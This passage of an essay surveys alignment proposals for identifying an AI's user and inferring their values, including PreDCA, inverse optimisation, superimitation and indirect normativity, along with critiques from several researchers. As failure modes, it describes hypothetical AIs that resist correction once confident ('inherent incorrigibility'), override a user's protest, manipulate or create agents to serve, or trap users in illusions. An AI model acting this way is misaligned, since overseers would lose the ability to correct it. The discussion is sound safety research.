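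Designers could shorten the list by counting any program that does roughly the same job as $G$. The farmer would then probably drop out, because somebody else would have built something similar. But they would have to decide how similar the program must be, and most people alive at the time could still have turned to sabotage.

The definition excludes anyone born after the program first ran, and anything the AI makes. The detection stage doesn't assume any particular behaviour for the AI, so an agent whose existence depends on that behaviour can't be a precursor, because its program doesn't count as running. The AI therefore can't build an agent that is easy to please and adopt it as its creator. It also gains nothing by altering the people who made it, since only their earlier selves could have prevented it from existing.

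### When the creator's decision was never in doubt

The test can fail for the most obvious creator. Suppose $\Theta$ already implies that the lead programmer writes the AI. To apply the test, we assume that the programmer doesn't write it, keep only the cases in which that is true, and check whether $G$ runs. $\Theta$ contains no such cases, so we are left with an inconsistent hypothesis whose total weight is zero, and we can't determine whether $G$ runs in it.

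Kosoy calls this kind of supposition a hard counterfactual. It makes sense only when the hypothesis leaves the matter open. An agent can usually treat its own next action as open, but it can't assume the same about other people's past actions.

An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case. If a hypothesis leaves the programmer's decision completely open, the worst case may be that the programmer never builds the AI. Nothing in the AI's policy would improve that outcome, so the hypothesis has almost no influence on what the AI does. Kosoy considers such a hypothesis effectively falsified.

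The test works in an intermediate case, where the programmer builds the AI only if they expect it to behave in a certain way, much as Omega fills the second box only if it expects the player to leave the first. The AI's policy then affects whether the AI exists, so the hypothesis keeps its influence, and the programmer could still have decided against building it. Real engineers do abandon designs that look likely to misbehave, but a definition of "creator" shouldn't depend on their caution.

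Kosoy also suggested that hypotheses that fix the programmer's decision might take so many bits to write down that the AI could ignore them. That may not be true in a deterministic universe, where a short set of laws might fix everyone's decisions.

One repair is what Kosoy calls a soft counterfactual. The AI considers $\Theta$ together with its coarsenings, which are hypotheses that agree with $\Theta$ but leave more open. It gathers all the coarsenings in its simplicity prior, applies the supposition to the whole collection, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1.

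For example, suppose $\Theta$ takes 100 bits and implies that the programmer builds the AI. A 103-bit coarsening leaves the programmer's decision open, and a 113-bit one also leaves open whether a rival would have written exactly the same program. When we suppose that the programmer refuses, we rule out $\Theta$. The 103-bit coarsening has 1,024 times the weight of the 113-bit one, so it gets 99.9% of the remaining weight. In the 103-bit coarsening, $G$ never runs without the programmer, so the programmer counts as a precursor after all.

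This example assumes that no vaguer hypothesis interferes. A hypothesis under which anything might happen is a coarsening of every other hypothesis and takes very few bits to write, so it could easily outweigh the useful coarsenings. Kosoy's sketch has no rule to exclude it.

Kosoy's other repair applies the bridge transform twice. Recall that $\Gamma$ is the set of tables that assign an output to every program, and $\Phi$ is the set of physical histories. Let $Q$ be the programs whose causes we want to find, and let $\Delta$ be the set of output tables for those programs alone. Writing $\square(X)$ for the hypotheses about $X$, and $2^X$ for the collection of all subsets of $X$, the calculation is

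$$\Theta \in \square(\Gamma\times\Phi)\;\to\; B \in \square(\Gamma\times 2^{\Gamma}\times\Phi)\;\to\; B^{\Delta} \in \square(\Gamma\times 2^{\Delta})\;\to\; C \in \square(\Gamma\times 2^{\Gamma}\times 2^{\Delta})$$

The first arrow is the ordinary bridge transform, which finds the outputs that each physical history determines. The middle arrow discards the history and keeps only a record of what it determined about the programs in $Q$. The last arrow applies the bridge transform again, with this record in place of the physical world. The result, $C$, specifies which programs affect whether the programs in $Q$ run.

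If $Q$ contains only the AI, the second transform finds the programs that control whether the universe runs the AI. These include the lead programmer's deliberation, because a refusal would have kept the AI from running, but not a chess program on the programmer's phone. If $Q$ contains every program, the calculation returns every program that is running. Kosoy found two natural ways to carry out the middle step and wasn't sure which was correct.

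Applying the transform twice doesn't fully solve the problem of certainty. If something is certain under a hypothesis, the bridge transform treats it as settled everywhere. A programmer who was certain to build the AI would therefore count among its causes, but so would anyone else whose decisions were certain under the hypothesis, even people with no connection to the AI. Kosoy named undiscovered conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor as one of the main worries about PreDCA.

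### Sorting the precursors

Once the AI has its list of precursors, it sorts them into three classes. It should label humans "benign". It should label animals, earlier AIs and other non-human agents that really belong to its past "irrelevant", so that it neither serves them nor treats them as a threat. "Malign" is for the kind of agent that would run a hostile simulation. Kosoy only requires the classifier to recognise at least one such agent in most of the hostile simulations, measured by their probability.

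The classifier could use the measure of agency, which estimates how intelligent each precursor is, and related estimates of how much computation each has available. Designers could add a rough model of the human brain based on neuroscience, along with whatever they know about other AIs. For example, a precursor that thinks a thousand times faster than any brain is probably not a person.

Kosoy conceded that there was no concrete plan for building such a classifier, and that building one would require knowledge from outside computer science. Soto doubts that a rough model of human thinking would help much. The designers can describe how people compute, but not what they are made of, unless they first work out how to match human concepts to the AI's physics. An impostor only has to resemble a person in the respects the model covers. Kosoy later thought the protocol might not need the brain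 model at all, partly because with a better way of finding the user, it would rely less on the classifier.

Even a perfect classifier would remove only the earlier AI from the table above. The programmer, the chip engineer, the grandmother, the buyer and the stranger are all benign humans, as are the medieval farmer and all the programmer's ancestors. A mistake here may be hard to undo. Kosoy warns that once the AI is confident it has found and sorted its precursors correctly, it will defer to people only as far as the resulting utility function requires.

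### Finding the user by causal closeness

To narrow the list further, Kosoy proposed looking for the precursor with the closest two-way connection to the AI. In physics, an event's "light cone" is the region of space and time that it can influence or that can influence it. Kosoy defines similar cones for agents. The AI's future cone begins when it first runs and contains everything its actions can affect. Its past cone, drawn from a later time $t$, contains everything that could have affected it by then. If someone is in both cones, the AI has affected them and they have affected it in return by time $t$. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor for whom this happens earliest.

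In the household example, the buyer is the user because the buyer closes the shortest loop. The AI displays a symbol as soon as it starts, the buyer reads it and answers, and the camera picks up the answer after two seconds. The lead programmer gets an automatic report the next morning and sends an update that evening, so that loop takes more than a day. The grandmother died before the AI ran, and the stranger never hears of it, so neither closes a loop.

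To measure these connections, the AI considers what would have happened if one agent had acted at random at some point, and asks how much another agent's observations would reveal about the action. The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(A;O) = \sum_{a,o} p(a,o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,o)}{p(a)\,p(o)}$$

where $A$ is the random action and $O$ is the observation. If the AI shows one of four equally likely symbols, a buyer who reads the screen gets 2 bits. A neighbour who can see through the window only whether the symbol is light or dark gets 1 bit, assuming that two of the symbols are light and two are dark. Someone in another town gets none.

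The two directions aren't equally easy to measure, because the buyer can read every symbol on the screen but no camera can record every nerve signal in the buyer's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests choosing in advance a time $t$ by which only the intended user should have closed the loop, and picking the agent who does so at the highest level of mutual information. *agency from a causal perspective* lists a closely related quantity, causal channel capacity, among the possible measures of an agent's influence. Capacity is the most mutual information one could get by choosing how often to take each action.

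*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the simplest arrangement. The AI starts up in a room with the user, who can see everything it prints, and it can watch the user through a camera. No other agent has such a short and tight feedback loop with the AI early in its history, which identifies the user. Analyzing this loop also shows when the AI first began to influence the user. The AI takes its goal only from the user's life before that moment, so it has no incentive to change the user's mind.

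The AI still needs the precursor test, or it could create a new agent with an even tighter loop and declare it the user. A burglar who arrives a month later won't become the user, because the AI looks only at its early history. But a burglar who is in the room when the AI first starts will probably have the tightest loop, and also counts as a precursor because they could have smashed the machine before it ran.

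Kosoy warns that the room mustn't contain any other agents, and that the designers must set the agency threshold correctly, or they risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect. A more likely intruder than an insect would be a monitoring program that checks every message before the user sees it. If the program can send messages back, it may close the loop in milliseconds. A high enough agency threshold or the classifier might rule it out, but a capable AI working as a monitor would pass the threshold.

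Having two people in the room causes a different problem, because the AI discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one. Suppose two engineers sat together at the keyboard, and the AI gives this hypothesis 99% probability and the remaining 1% to false hypotheses in which only one person was there. The AI discards the true hypothesis and must choose its user from the false ones. In this example, more evidence about the second engineer makes the problem worse.

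The AI also has to infer who was present from the traces that remain. One commenter on the protocol noted that someone could erase evidence about the past or plant false evidence. Soto replied that events leave so many physical traces that a sufficiently capable AI should detect a forgery, and that an AI too weak to do so would also be less dangerous. The commenter asked whether anyone could prove that enough traces would survive, since destroying many things at once might remove more information than the AI could recover from elsewhere. Nobody in the discussion offered such a proof. For example, if the AI met its user in a single room, a fire there might destroy most of the evidence.

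### Authors and their signatures

The household AI now serves the buyer, who had no part in building it. Causal closeness selects whoever meets the AI first, and that person will be one of its makers only if the makers arrange to be there. An AI meant to serve its makers needs a narrower definition of a maker than the precursor test.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy's *Designometry* brings together methods for identifying who made an object. They adopt the philosopher Risto Hilpinen's definition that an object is an artifact if and only if it has an author. They then ask whether the object is an artifact and, if so, whose mind created it. They identify each artifact by the mind that began producing it and by when and where production started.

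This definition rules out most of the precursors in the table. Neither the grandmother nor the stranger began producing the AI. The buyer is harder to rule out, since a customer who orders a custom machine might count as having started the work. It is also unclear whether the lead programmer began anything if the company's founders had already hired a team. The definition also covers things that nobody intended to make, such as the scraps of cloth left over when a tailor cuts a coat. An AI produced by accident in an experiment would therefore have an author, even though that author never had a purpose for it.

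The precursor test depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently, while many of the methods that Ziesche and Yampolskiy survey look for a signature in the object itself. Archaeologists have found fingerprints on clay artifacts, and machine-learning programs can identify who wrote C and C++ source code by its style. Identifying the programmer is much harder when only the compiled program is available. Identifying who made a neural network from its weights would presumably be harder still, because the weights come from a training process and are not typed by a person.

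Coding style can help identify an AI's creators where a causal test is too broad. A programmer's grandmother is one of the causes of the AI, but she left no trace of her style in the code. However, people can imitate a style, and methods for identifying who wrote something by its style exist partly to expose forgeries. An AI that identified its creators by their coding style would serve anyone who could copy it. It might also overlook the chip engineer and everyone else whose work left no mark on the program.

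### Many builders, and builders that are AIs

Large AI systems can have thousands of builders. Ziesche and Yampolskiy recognise that some artifacts have several authors, but their formula allows only one mind per artifact. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes a single user and leaves groups "as an exercise to the reader". The single-user assumption is least accurate for AIs available to the public. As *agency from a causal perspective* points out, a language model may interact only with its developers or with millions of users. In the second case, many people may have loops of similar length.

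The choice of whom to count can reverse the AI's instructions. Suppose 700 of a company's 1,000 employees want its new AI to help the company expand quickly, and the other 300 want the AI to be cautious. Four of the five people at the console during the launch favour caution. An AI that counted every employee equally would pursue expansion, while one that counted only the people at the console would be cautious. An AI that served every human precursor would give most of the votes to people who had never heard of the company, many of them dead. Someone has to choose one of these rules before the AI starts, and the builders may disagree about which one.

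Kosoy has suggested that a group whose members cooperate well enough behaves like one agent with a single utility function, which already reflects whatever bargain they have reached. The agent detector might then find the company itself. This would be convenient, but a company in a power struggle may not have reached a stable bargain. The detector might also return both the company and each of its employees, and the AI would then have to decide whether to count only the company as its creator or all of them.

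In a speculative footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests that the AI could itself arrange cooperation among all the agents who could affect its creation or that of similar AIs. That would bring back nearly the full list of precursors, but with a better reason for including them. The stranger at the power line could have stopped the project, and people who can stop a project usually have some say in its terms. But the same reasoning seems to reward anyone who acquires the power to sabotage an AI project, even if they never intended to use it.

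AIs now write much of the code for their successors, so the earlier AI in the table is an increasingly important precursor. Suppose engineers build model A, which writes most of model B, which writes nearly all of model C. The engineers still pass the precursor test for C because C would never have run if they had refused to build A, and the same is true of the humans at the start of any longer chain.

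Selecting by causal closeness could soon stop picking out the engineers. If B starts C, tests it and answers its questions for the first week, B interacts with C far more closely than anyone else does. A good classifier would label B irrelevant, and C would then look for the causally closest human, who might be a technician who happened to read a log file on the third day. A worse classifier might label B as human, especially if B learned to think and write from human text, and C would then serve B. If B faithfully serves its engineers, the mistake may do little harm, but any error in B's idea of what they want would pass to C.

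## Working out what the identified person wants

Suppose the AI has found the right person, Anna, and now has to find out what she wants. Kosoy's method is inverse optimisation, the reverse of looking for behaviour that achieves a given goal. It starts from Anna's behaviour and looks for a goal that the behaviour achieves far better than chance, such as the green lawn in the gardener example.

### Scoring a guess about somebody's goal

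The search uses the same measure that tells agents apart from other programs. Kosoy and Appel define it for any program $G$:

$$g(G\mid\xi;\zeta,L) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\Big[L_{\mathrm{pol}}(G,\pi,\zeta)\le L_{\mathrm{pol}}(G,G^*,\zeta)\Big]$$

$G^*$ is the policy that $G$ follows, and $\pi$ is a random policy from a baseline distribution $\xi$. $L$ is a loss function, so lower values are better, and $\zeta$ is a prior over universes. $L_{\mathrm{pol}}$ is the expected loss of a policy in the worst case. The bracket selects the random policies that do at least as well as $G^*$.

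A policy drawn at random from $\xi$ could be the program's own, which would do equally well, so the probability can't fall below the chance of drawing that policy. If $\xi$ is a simplicity prior and the policy takes 500 bits to describe, $g$ can't be much above 500. The theory therefore has no counterpart to AIXI, which has the highest possible score. Kosoy and Appel expected that for any finite score, some programs would exceed it, but they hadn't proved this.

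The formula needs a loss function. To infer Anna's, the AI scores many possible goals and subtracts from each score the number of bits needed to state that goal. Suppose Anna eats ten lunches in a canteen that offers four dishes a day. Two of the dishes contain meat, and the cheapest never does. Anna never chooses meat and takes the cheapest dish seven times. The baseline picks each dish with equal probability, and the bit counts are made up for the example.

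| Possible goal | Random policies that do at least as well | $g$ in bits | Bits to state the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid meat | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Choose the cheapest dish | About 1 in 285 | 8.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Avoid meat, then choose the cheapest dish | About 1 in 5,960 | 12.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Eat exactly these ten dishes in this order | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| Eat as much meat as possible | All | 0 | 4 | −4 |
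| Nothing matters | All | 0 | 1 | −1 |

After ten lunches, the best explanation is that Anna wants to avoid meat. If she keeps choosing the same way for another ten lunches, that goal scores 16, but avoiding meat and then saving money scores 17.1, so more evidence can justify attributing a more complicated goal to her.

The number of bits needed to state a goal depends on the language. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that this makes any answer arbitrary for a rock, but expresses the hope that answers will be stable for highly capable agents. It also proposes a version of the measure that searches for a goal and a set of beliefs together and penalises the bits needed to state both. Under this version, a policy scores highly if no short program would do as well. One reader objected that a very short program would get a low score even though it can be an excellent optimiser, given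 enough time to try everything. Kosoy agreed, and regards this version as a toy model until it takes computing time into account.

Even perfect behaviour doesn't fully determine a goal. Kosoy had conjectured that if the same AIXI policy is optimal for two utility functions, then near any possible history one must be roughly a rescaled copy of the other. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked about changing the value of a strange Go position that a good player would never reach. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was plainly false as stated, because if the agent never takes some action, the utility of everything after that action can be set to zero without changing the agent's behaviour. Some other version of the conjecture may still be true. A powerful AI could bring about situations that Anna would never have reached herself, and her behaviour may reveal very little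 about how she would rank them.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

People often fail to get what they want. If Anna keeps putting off a visit to the dentist, she may not care about her teeth, or she may care but procrastinate. Mindermann and Armstrong argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that neither behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations can settle such questions.

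Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If a person called Anna has policy $\pi$, any pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$ explains it. They assume that the AI already knows exactly what Anna would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help it choose between these pairs.

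Without further assumptions, any reward function is possible, since we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the person's policy $\pi$. If an AI knows nothing about the planner, then whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. But three absurd explanations of Anna's behaviour are very simple:

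| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for doing exactly what Anna does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for doing exactly what Anna does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| No preferences | 0 for everything | Produces Anna's behaviour whatever the reward |

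Any pair that explains Anna's behaviour also describes it, because applying the planner to the reward function produces that behaviour. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. Each pair in the table consists of that description and a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length.

Suppose Anna's behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe and each of these pairs takes 10,050. A sensible account, in which she wants healthy teeth but procrastinates, takes 10,400. A simplicity prior then makes each absurd account $2^{350}$ times as probable as the sensible one. We can also reverse the sign of the sensible reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of its input, which leaves Anna's behaviour the same because the two reversals cancel out. If the reversals add 5 bits, the reversed account is 1/32 as probable as the sensible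 one, which is far too high for a theory that would have the AI work against everything Anna wants.

The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by noting how much detail such an account needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to quantify every bias of this kind. It also has to identify which choices are mistakes, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and with the order of the questions. The result for the reversed account doesn't depend on the conjecture. Both results require a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

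Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about rationality or values that it cannot get from observation. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes the opposite view, that one can infer a utility function from a policy. Kosoy's measure rejects all three absurd accounts, and the last three rows of the lunch table show why. The first account gives Anna the goal of eating an exact list of dishes, but the information needed to state the list cancels everything the goal gains. Anna eats no meat, so she would eat at least as much of it under any random policy. A love of meat therefore gains nothing, and neither does indifference. But the measure works because it is built on the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they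 want, which is also a normative assumption, although a modest one.

The measure can also be wrong in particular cases. Suppose Anna tries to cut down on sugar by buying yoghurts labelled "low-fat", which happen to be the sweetest in the shop. She gets much more sugar than a random shopper would. Because the measure is based only on her purchases, it would indicate that she wants sugar.

### What source code and thoughts add

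Kosoy argues that the physicalist measure uses much more than outward behaviour, because it also covers the computations an agent carries out, which Kosoy compares to conscious thoughts. If the AI can find Anna's thoughts in the universe, it may discover that she reads the label, concludes that the yoghurt is healthy, and never looks at the sugar content. Her source code would also determine what she would do in situations that no camera has recorded.

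This evidence alone doesn't defeat the 2018 result. Mindermann and Armstrong already give the AI Anna's complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. If we add her thoughts to the policy, we can add them to the absurd accounts too. The perfectly rational Anna now gets a reward for having exactly those thoughts, and reversing both signs still changes nothing. Her thoughts become useful once the AI assumes she is reasonably competent, because then they can show whether a strange choice comes from a false belief or an unusual taste.

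A program's internal structure might also help identify what the person wants. A brain may contain parts that correspond to the planner and the reward function in an explanation of its behaviour, such as one circuit that compares plans and another that estimates how good an outcome is. A rule that favours explanations whose parts match the mechanism might rule out the reversed account. The 2018 result doesn't address such a rule, because it treats a person as a table of behaviour. But the rule would be another normative assumption, and Kosoy's formula doesn't contain it. The formula uses an agent's source code mainly to locate the agent in the universe.

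The 2022 essay *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes a related approach. An AI learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose plans, and we look for people's goals inside that model. Engineers already know how to train such models, whereas nobody can run the bridge transform on a universe. But even a model that predicts Anna perfectly doesn't show which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, because the sensible account and its reverse make the same predictions.

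### Aliens, committees and homeopathy

Kosoy defended this approach in 2016, in an exchange with the alignment researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano. Kosoy wanted to define what it means for a physical agent to have values, then find a procedure that extracts them from the agent's source code, observations of the agent, or both. Taylor replied that the procedure would need a model of human imperfections, and expected the work to look more like psychology than decision theory.

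Taylor also complained that a wrong extraction gives no feedback. If a program predicts that Anna will order tea and she orders coffee, its designers know it was wrong. If it wrongly concludes that she values comfort more than freedom, her later behavior may never contradict it. Taylor thought the designers would more or less have to solve cognitive science on the first try, and preferred systems that rely on short-term predictions of people, which the designers can check.

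Kosoy answered with a thought experiment about intelligent aliens, called Zerg, whose values and biases are unlike ours. If the Zerg cooperated, and thousands of brilliant people studied them for generations, we would probably come to understand what they value. If we never could, it would be hard to explain how one person can understand another. After the Zerg, we could study other species. Kosoy compared this to discovering physical laws. Solomonoff's theory describes that process mathematically, so Kosoy expected that the discovery of values could be described mathematically too.

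The argument makes it plausible that some method exists, but the researchers in the story are human and would bring their own ideas about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong would say that the researchers' conclusions depend heavily on these ideas. Kosoy suggested that we can leave the psychological research to the AI if we can specify what would count as success, but Taylor doubted that anyone could specify that.

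Christiano had doubts even about the human case, and didn't think any ranking of states of affairs represented Christiano's own behaviour well. A person may consist of several processes that want different things, or have preferences that change over time or with the available options. People may also dislike some of their own preferences, and where they end up may depend on the order in which they think things through. Kosoy replied that the question is whether a utility function is a good standard for judging choices. When people notice a bias in themselves, they usually conclude that they made a stupid choice, not that they have no idea what they want. That is a fair point about individual corrections, but it doesn't show that all of a person's corrections would lead to the same utility function.

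Christiano then asked what the procedure would extract from a committee. Kosoy answered that if the members cooperate so well that no alternative would help one without hurting another, the committee acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose a two-member committee has three options. A park is worth 10 to the first member and 0 to the second, a library is worth 7 and 6, and a road is worth 0 and 8. They choose the library. If the weights sum to 1, any weight on the first member between 2/9 and 2/3 is consistent with this choice, so the AI might settle on the midpoint, 4/9.

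The AI can build things that the committee couldn't. Suppose it can offer a park worth 30 to the first member and 0 to the second, or a much better library worth 12 to each. If the first member's weight is 4/9, the park scores 13.3 and the library 12, so the AI builds the park and the second member gets nothing. Under Nash bargaining, a standard solution that maximises the product of the members' gains, both the committee and the AI would choose a library. Kosoy noticed that a fair bargain over the old options needn't give a fair bargain over the new ones, but wasn't sure how serious the flaw was. Christiano's more basic objection was that hardly any real committee has reached an efficient compromise, and that assuming one has done so avoids the difficult part.

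Kosoy modelled this kind of imperfection with an example about medicine. A patient wants whichever pill works and is 90% confident that homeopathy does, but a controlled trial has favoured conventional medicine. When the patient is in a hurry, they don't connect the trial with the question and take the homeopathic pill. When they have time to think, they realise that trials are reliable and take the conventional pill. If they have time to think only once in ten illnesses, they choose homeopathy 90% of the time.

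One simple goal, to take whatever works, explains both kinds of choice if the AI accounts for what the patient believed each time. An AI that only counted pills would conclude that the patient prefers homeopathy. Kosoy expected the values an AI extracted to depend mostly on cases in which people had thought hard. However, an AI that chooses beliefs and goals together risks overfitting, because it can explain almost any behaviour. It could decide, for example, that the patient knows the homeopathic pill is useless but likes the taste. Kosoy recognised this risk and hoped that the right mathematics would strike a good balance.

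Wei Dai asked what the procedure would do if the aliens thought their values depended on unsolved philosophical questions. Kosoy replied with an example in which the Zerg hold red cubes sacred, abhor blue eggs, and disagree about blue cubes. If they would eventually decide that blue cubes are sacred, the AI should count this in favour of blue cubes now. Anna's utility function would then include conclusions she hasn't reached yet. This is close to Christiano's proposal, indirect normativity, which defines the goal by what a person would say after very long deliberation.

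Kosoy had two partial answers to the lack of feedback. A powerful mathematical program could rank simple, formally specified scenarios by the extracted utility function, and people could check whether the ranking looked right. The designers could also train the extraction procedure on artificial agents whose goals they had chosen, then apply it to people. Christiano objected that humans would be far more complicated than any of the training examples, so success on the artificial agents might not carry over.

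Christiano added that even a correct utility function may be impossible to evaluate. Suppose Anna hates texts that contain hidden messages. With good encryption, a text with a hidden message looks the same as one without, so the AI can't tell which texts she would hate even if it knows her preference perfectly. Kosoy responded that the AI could learn from examples generated together with their correct scores. They didn't agree on whether anyone could generate examples as complicated as real human values.

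### Turning wishes into a decision

PreDCA's assistance stage starts with the utility functions of all the human precursors. The AI combines these functions into one under each hypothesis about the universe, and must then combine the results across hypotheses. An imperfect agent's behaviour will usually fit several utility functions. Kosoy thought the AI could pick one arbitrarily or, more cautiously, prefer plans that none of the plausible functions ranks very low.

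Kosoy suggested two ways of combining the hypotheses. One is to put their utility functions on a common scale and add them up, weighted by probability. The other is to let the hypotheses vote on policies, with votes in proportion to their prior probabilities. In the opening example, the two groups of possible makers have 88.8% and 11.1% of the probability. Suppose plan X is worth 0.55 to the first group and nothing to the second, while plan Y is worth 0.5 to the first and 1 to the second. The weighted sum is about 0.49 for X and 0.56 for Y, so Y wins. In a vote, X wins because the first group slightly prefers it and has most of the votes.

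Adding up utilities lets the AI make a small sacrifice for one group to give another a large benefit, but it requires a common scale, and Kosoy left open how to choose one. If every utility function runs from 0 to 1, a group that cares only about a slightly nicer garden counts as much as one trying to prevent a famine. A vote avoids this problem, but its results can form a cycle. Suppose three hypotheses have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, and rank three policies in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB respectively. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Kosoy proposed a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which chooses at random, with odds set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. In this example, it chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

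Soto worries that an AI that serves people as they were before it could change them might lock in today's quirks. If people in 1700 had built such an AI, it might still be enforcing their views on religion and punishment. One reply is that most people want to be able to learn and change their minds, and an AI that found this wish in their utility function would respect it. But the wish may affect only a few of a person's choices, so a simpler goal that leaves it out could score higher, just as "avoid meat" beat the more accurate goal after ten lunches.

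Kosoy lists "inherent incorrigibility", the AI's limited deference to its users, among the weaknesses of PreDCA. This would make a mistake at this stage hard to correct. Suppose the AI has wrongly decided that Anna values comfort above everything else, and she tries to stop it from replacing her job with a pension. Her protest is some evidence about her values, but a confident AI may decide that she is mistaken. Together with Taylor's complaint, this means the designers can't fully test the extraction beforehand and may be unable to fix it afterwards.

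Kosoy replied that the idea of corrigibility is so vague that a complete theory might show there was no real problem to solve. Tools for reading an AI's internal reasoning could also reveal a bad extraction before the AI acts on it. Kosoy suggested adding the Hippocratic principle as well, to prevent catastrophic mistakes caused by ignorance.

### Superimitation

Kosoy's 2023 version of the protocol, physicalist superimitation (PSI), changes both how the AI finds its user and what it does for them. An ordinary imitator of Anna's chess would play as well as she does, mistakes included. Kosoy's "superimitator" takes her policy as input and pursues the same goals much more effectively, so it would try to win the games she was trying to win. Most research on learning rewards from behaviour aims only to match a person's performance or to improve on it by removing random errors.

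*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the AI can infer a goal exactly, if at all, only from a perfect agent, which would not need help pursuing it. A grandmaster's games make it obvious that the grandmaster wants to win. A beginner would gain far more from help, but their games are also consistent with wanting to finish quickly or to protect the queen at all costs. For any real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

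The AI therefore needs an advantage over the person it imitates. It could have extra sensors and actions, but if its goal refers to its own experiences, it might give itself the apparent experience of Anna enjoying herself without involving the real Anna. It could act alongside her, as in an assistance game, while knowing her full policy in advance. That would require it to observe everything she sees and does, and Kosoy worries that the AI might trap her in pleasant illusions. Kosoy prefers to give the AI a faster computer, or one that can run computations Anna can't. The AI could then improve on Anna by thinking more, even with the same information and actions.

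PSI still assumes that the user has a utility function. Kosoy later defended this assumption by arguing that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already treats people as having fairly well-defined values. Kosoy compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If people consist of several agents, or want different things at different times, the theory may need extending, or the parts may cooperate well enough to count as one agent.

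The analogy supports using utility functions as an approximation, but an AI may need a much better approximation than an astronomer does. An error of a few metres in the sun's centre of mass hardly affects a planet's orbit. But if a powerful AI searches for the highest-scoring outcome, a small error in the utility function could have enormous effects, because the search may favour the very outcomes that the function overvalues.

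Kosoy nevertheless thinks that, with PSI "or something in that vein", it may be easier to align a superintelligence that acts freely in the world than one confined to a narrow task. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, calls PSI promising but sees its main value as a proof of concept, and expects better ideas to follow. Kosoy hopes to build a superintelligence on PSI or a successor, but only after researchers have developed the theory much further and tested its assumptions on scaled-down systems. Even then, Kosoy would go ahead only if waiting for even stronger evidence had become infeasible because other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

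## Pointing at a person's answers instead of their utility function

If Anna's utility function is hard to infer from her behaviour, designers could instead tell the AI to pursue whatever she would settle on after thinking for long enough. They would then need a precise definition of Anna and of the conditions in which she thinks, but not a theory of which of her choices were mistakes, because she could work that out for herself.

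### A very long deliberation

Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned it into a precise goal. To Christiano's knowledge, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but Christiano didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

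The definition has two steps. The designers first record what a person sees, hears and does, and define the person as the shortest program that fits this record:

$$h^* = \arg\min_h\,\{\ell(h) : h \text{ reproduces the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs}\}$$

They then imagine $h^*$ in a comfortable environment with a very powerful computer and as much time as it wants. The AI adopts whatever values $h^*$ settles on. Like people, it can reason about the likely result without running the deliberation, and it can improve its guess by watching people or asking them. One early reader worried that guessing might not be enough, and that the AI might then consume the universe to compute the answer.

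Another reader thought it superficial to hand the problem to hypothetical people on hypothetical computers when real researchers could work on it now. The proposal makes more sense if time is short, because the designers can write down the goal before anyone has solved the philosophical problems.

Minds are also fragile, so a few errors in a model of Anna's brain might produce someone who thinks nothing like her. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a discussion of the proposal, Christiano replies that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a broken model soon makes predictions that contradict the record, which rules it out. This is convincing for situations like those in the record. But the record doesn't include Anna spending a thousand years alone with a vast computer, and two models that make the same predictions about her ordinary life could make different ones about that.

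The AI might also try to influence the deliberation so that $h^*$ chooses an easy goal. The usual answer is that the deliberation takes no input from the AI. However, $h^*$ may want to predict how the AI will carry out a goal before choosing it, and would then have to reason about the AI without giving in to its influence.

*An argument against indirect normativity* reports another objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The post leaves out the details because its forum banned the topic, but the replies mostly concern blackmail, in which a distant agent makes threats to gain control over the AI's goal. One reply points out that blackmail threatens many kinds of AI, whether or not they use indirect normativity. Another says that the people in the deliberation could refuse to bargain until they understood bargaining well. That would protect the deliberation, but the AI outside it could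 still lose a bargain.

Christiano later described the modelling step as mostly superseded. He thought the more important idea was to define a person's values by what they would actually do in favourable conditions.

### A week between two files

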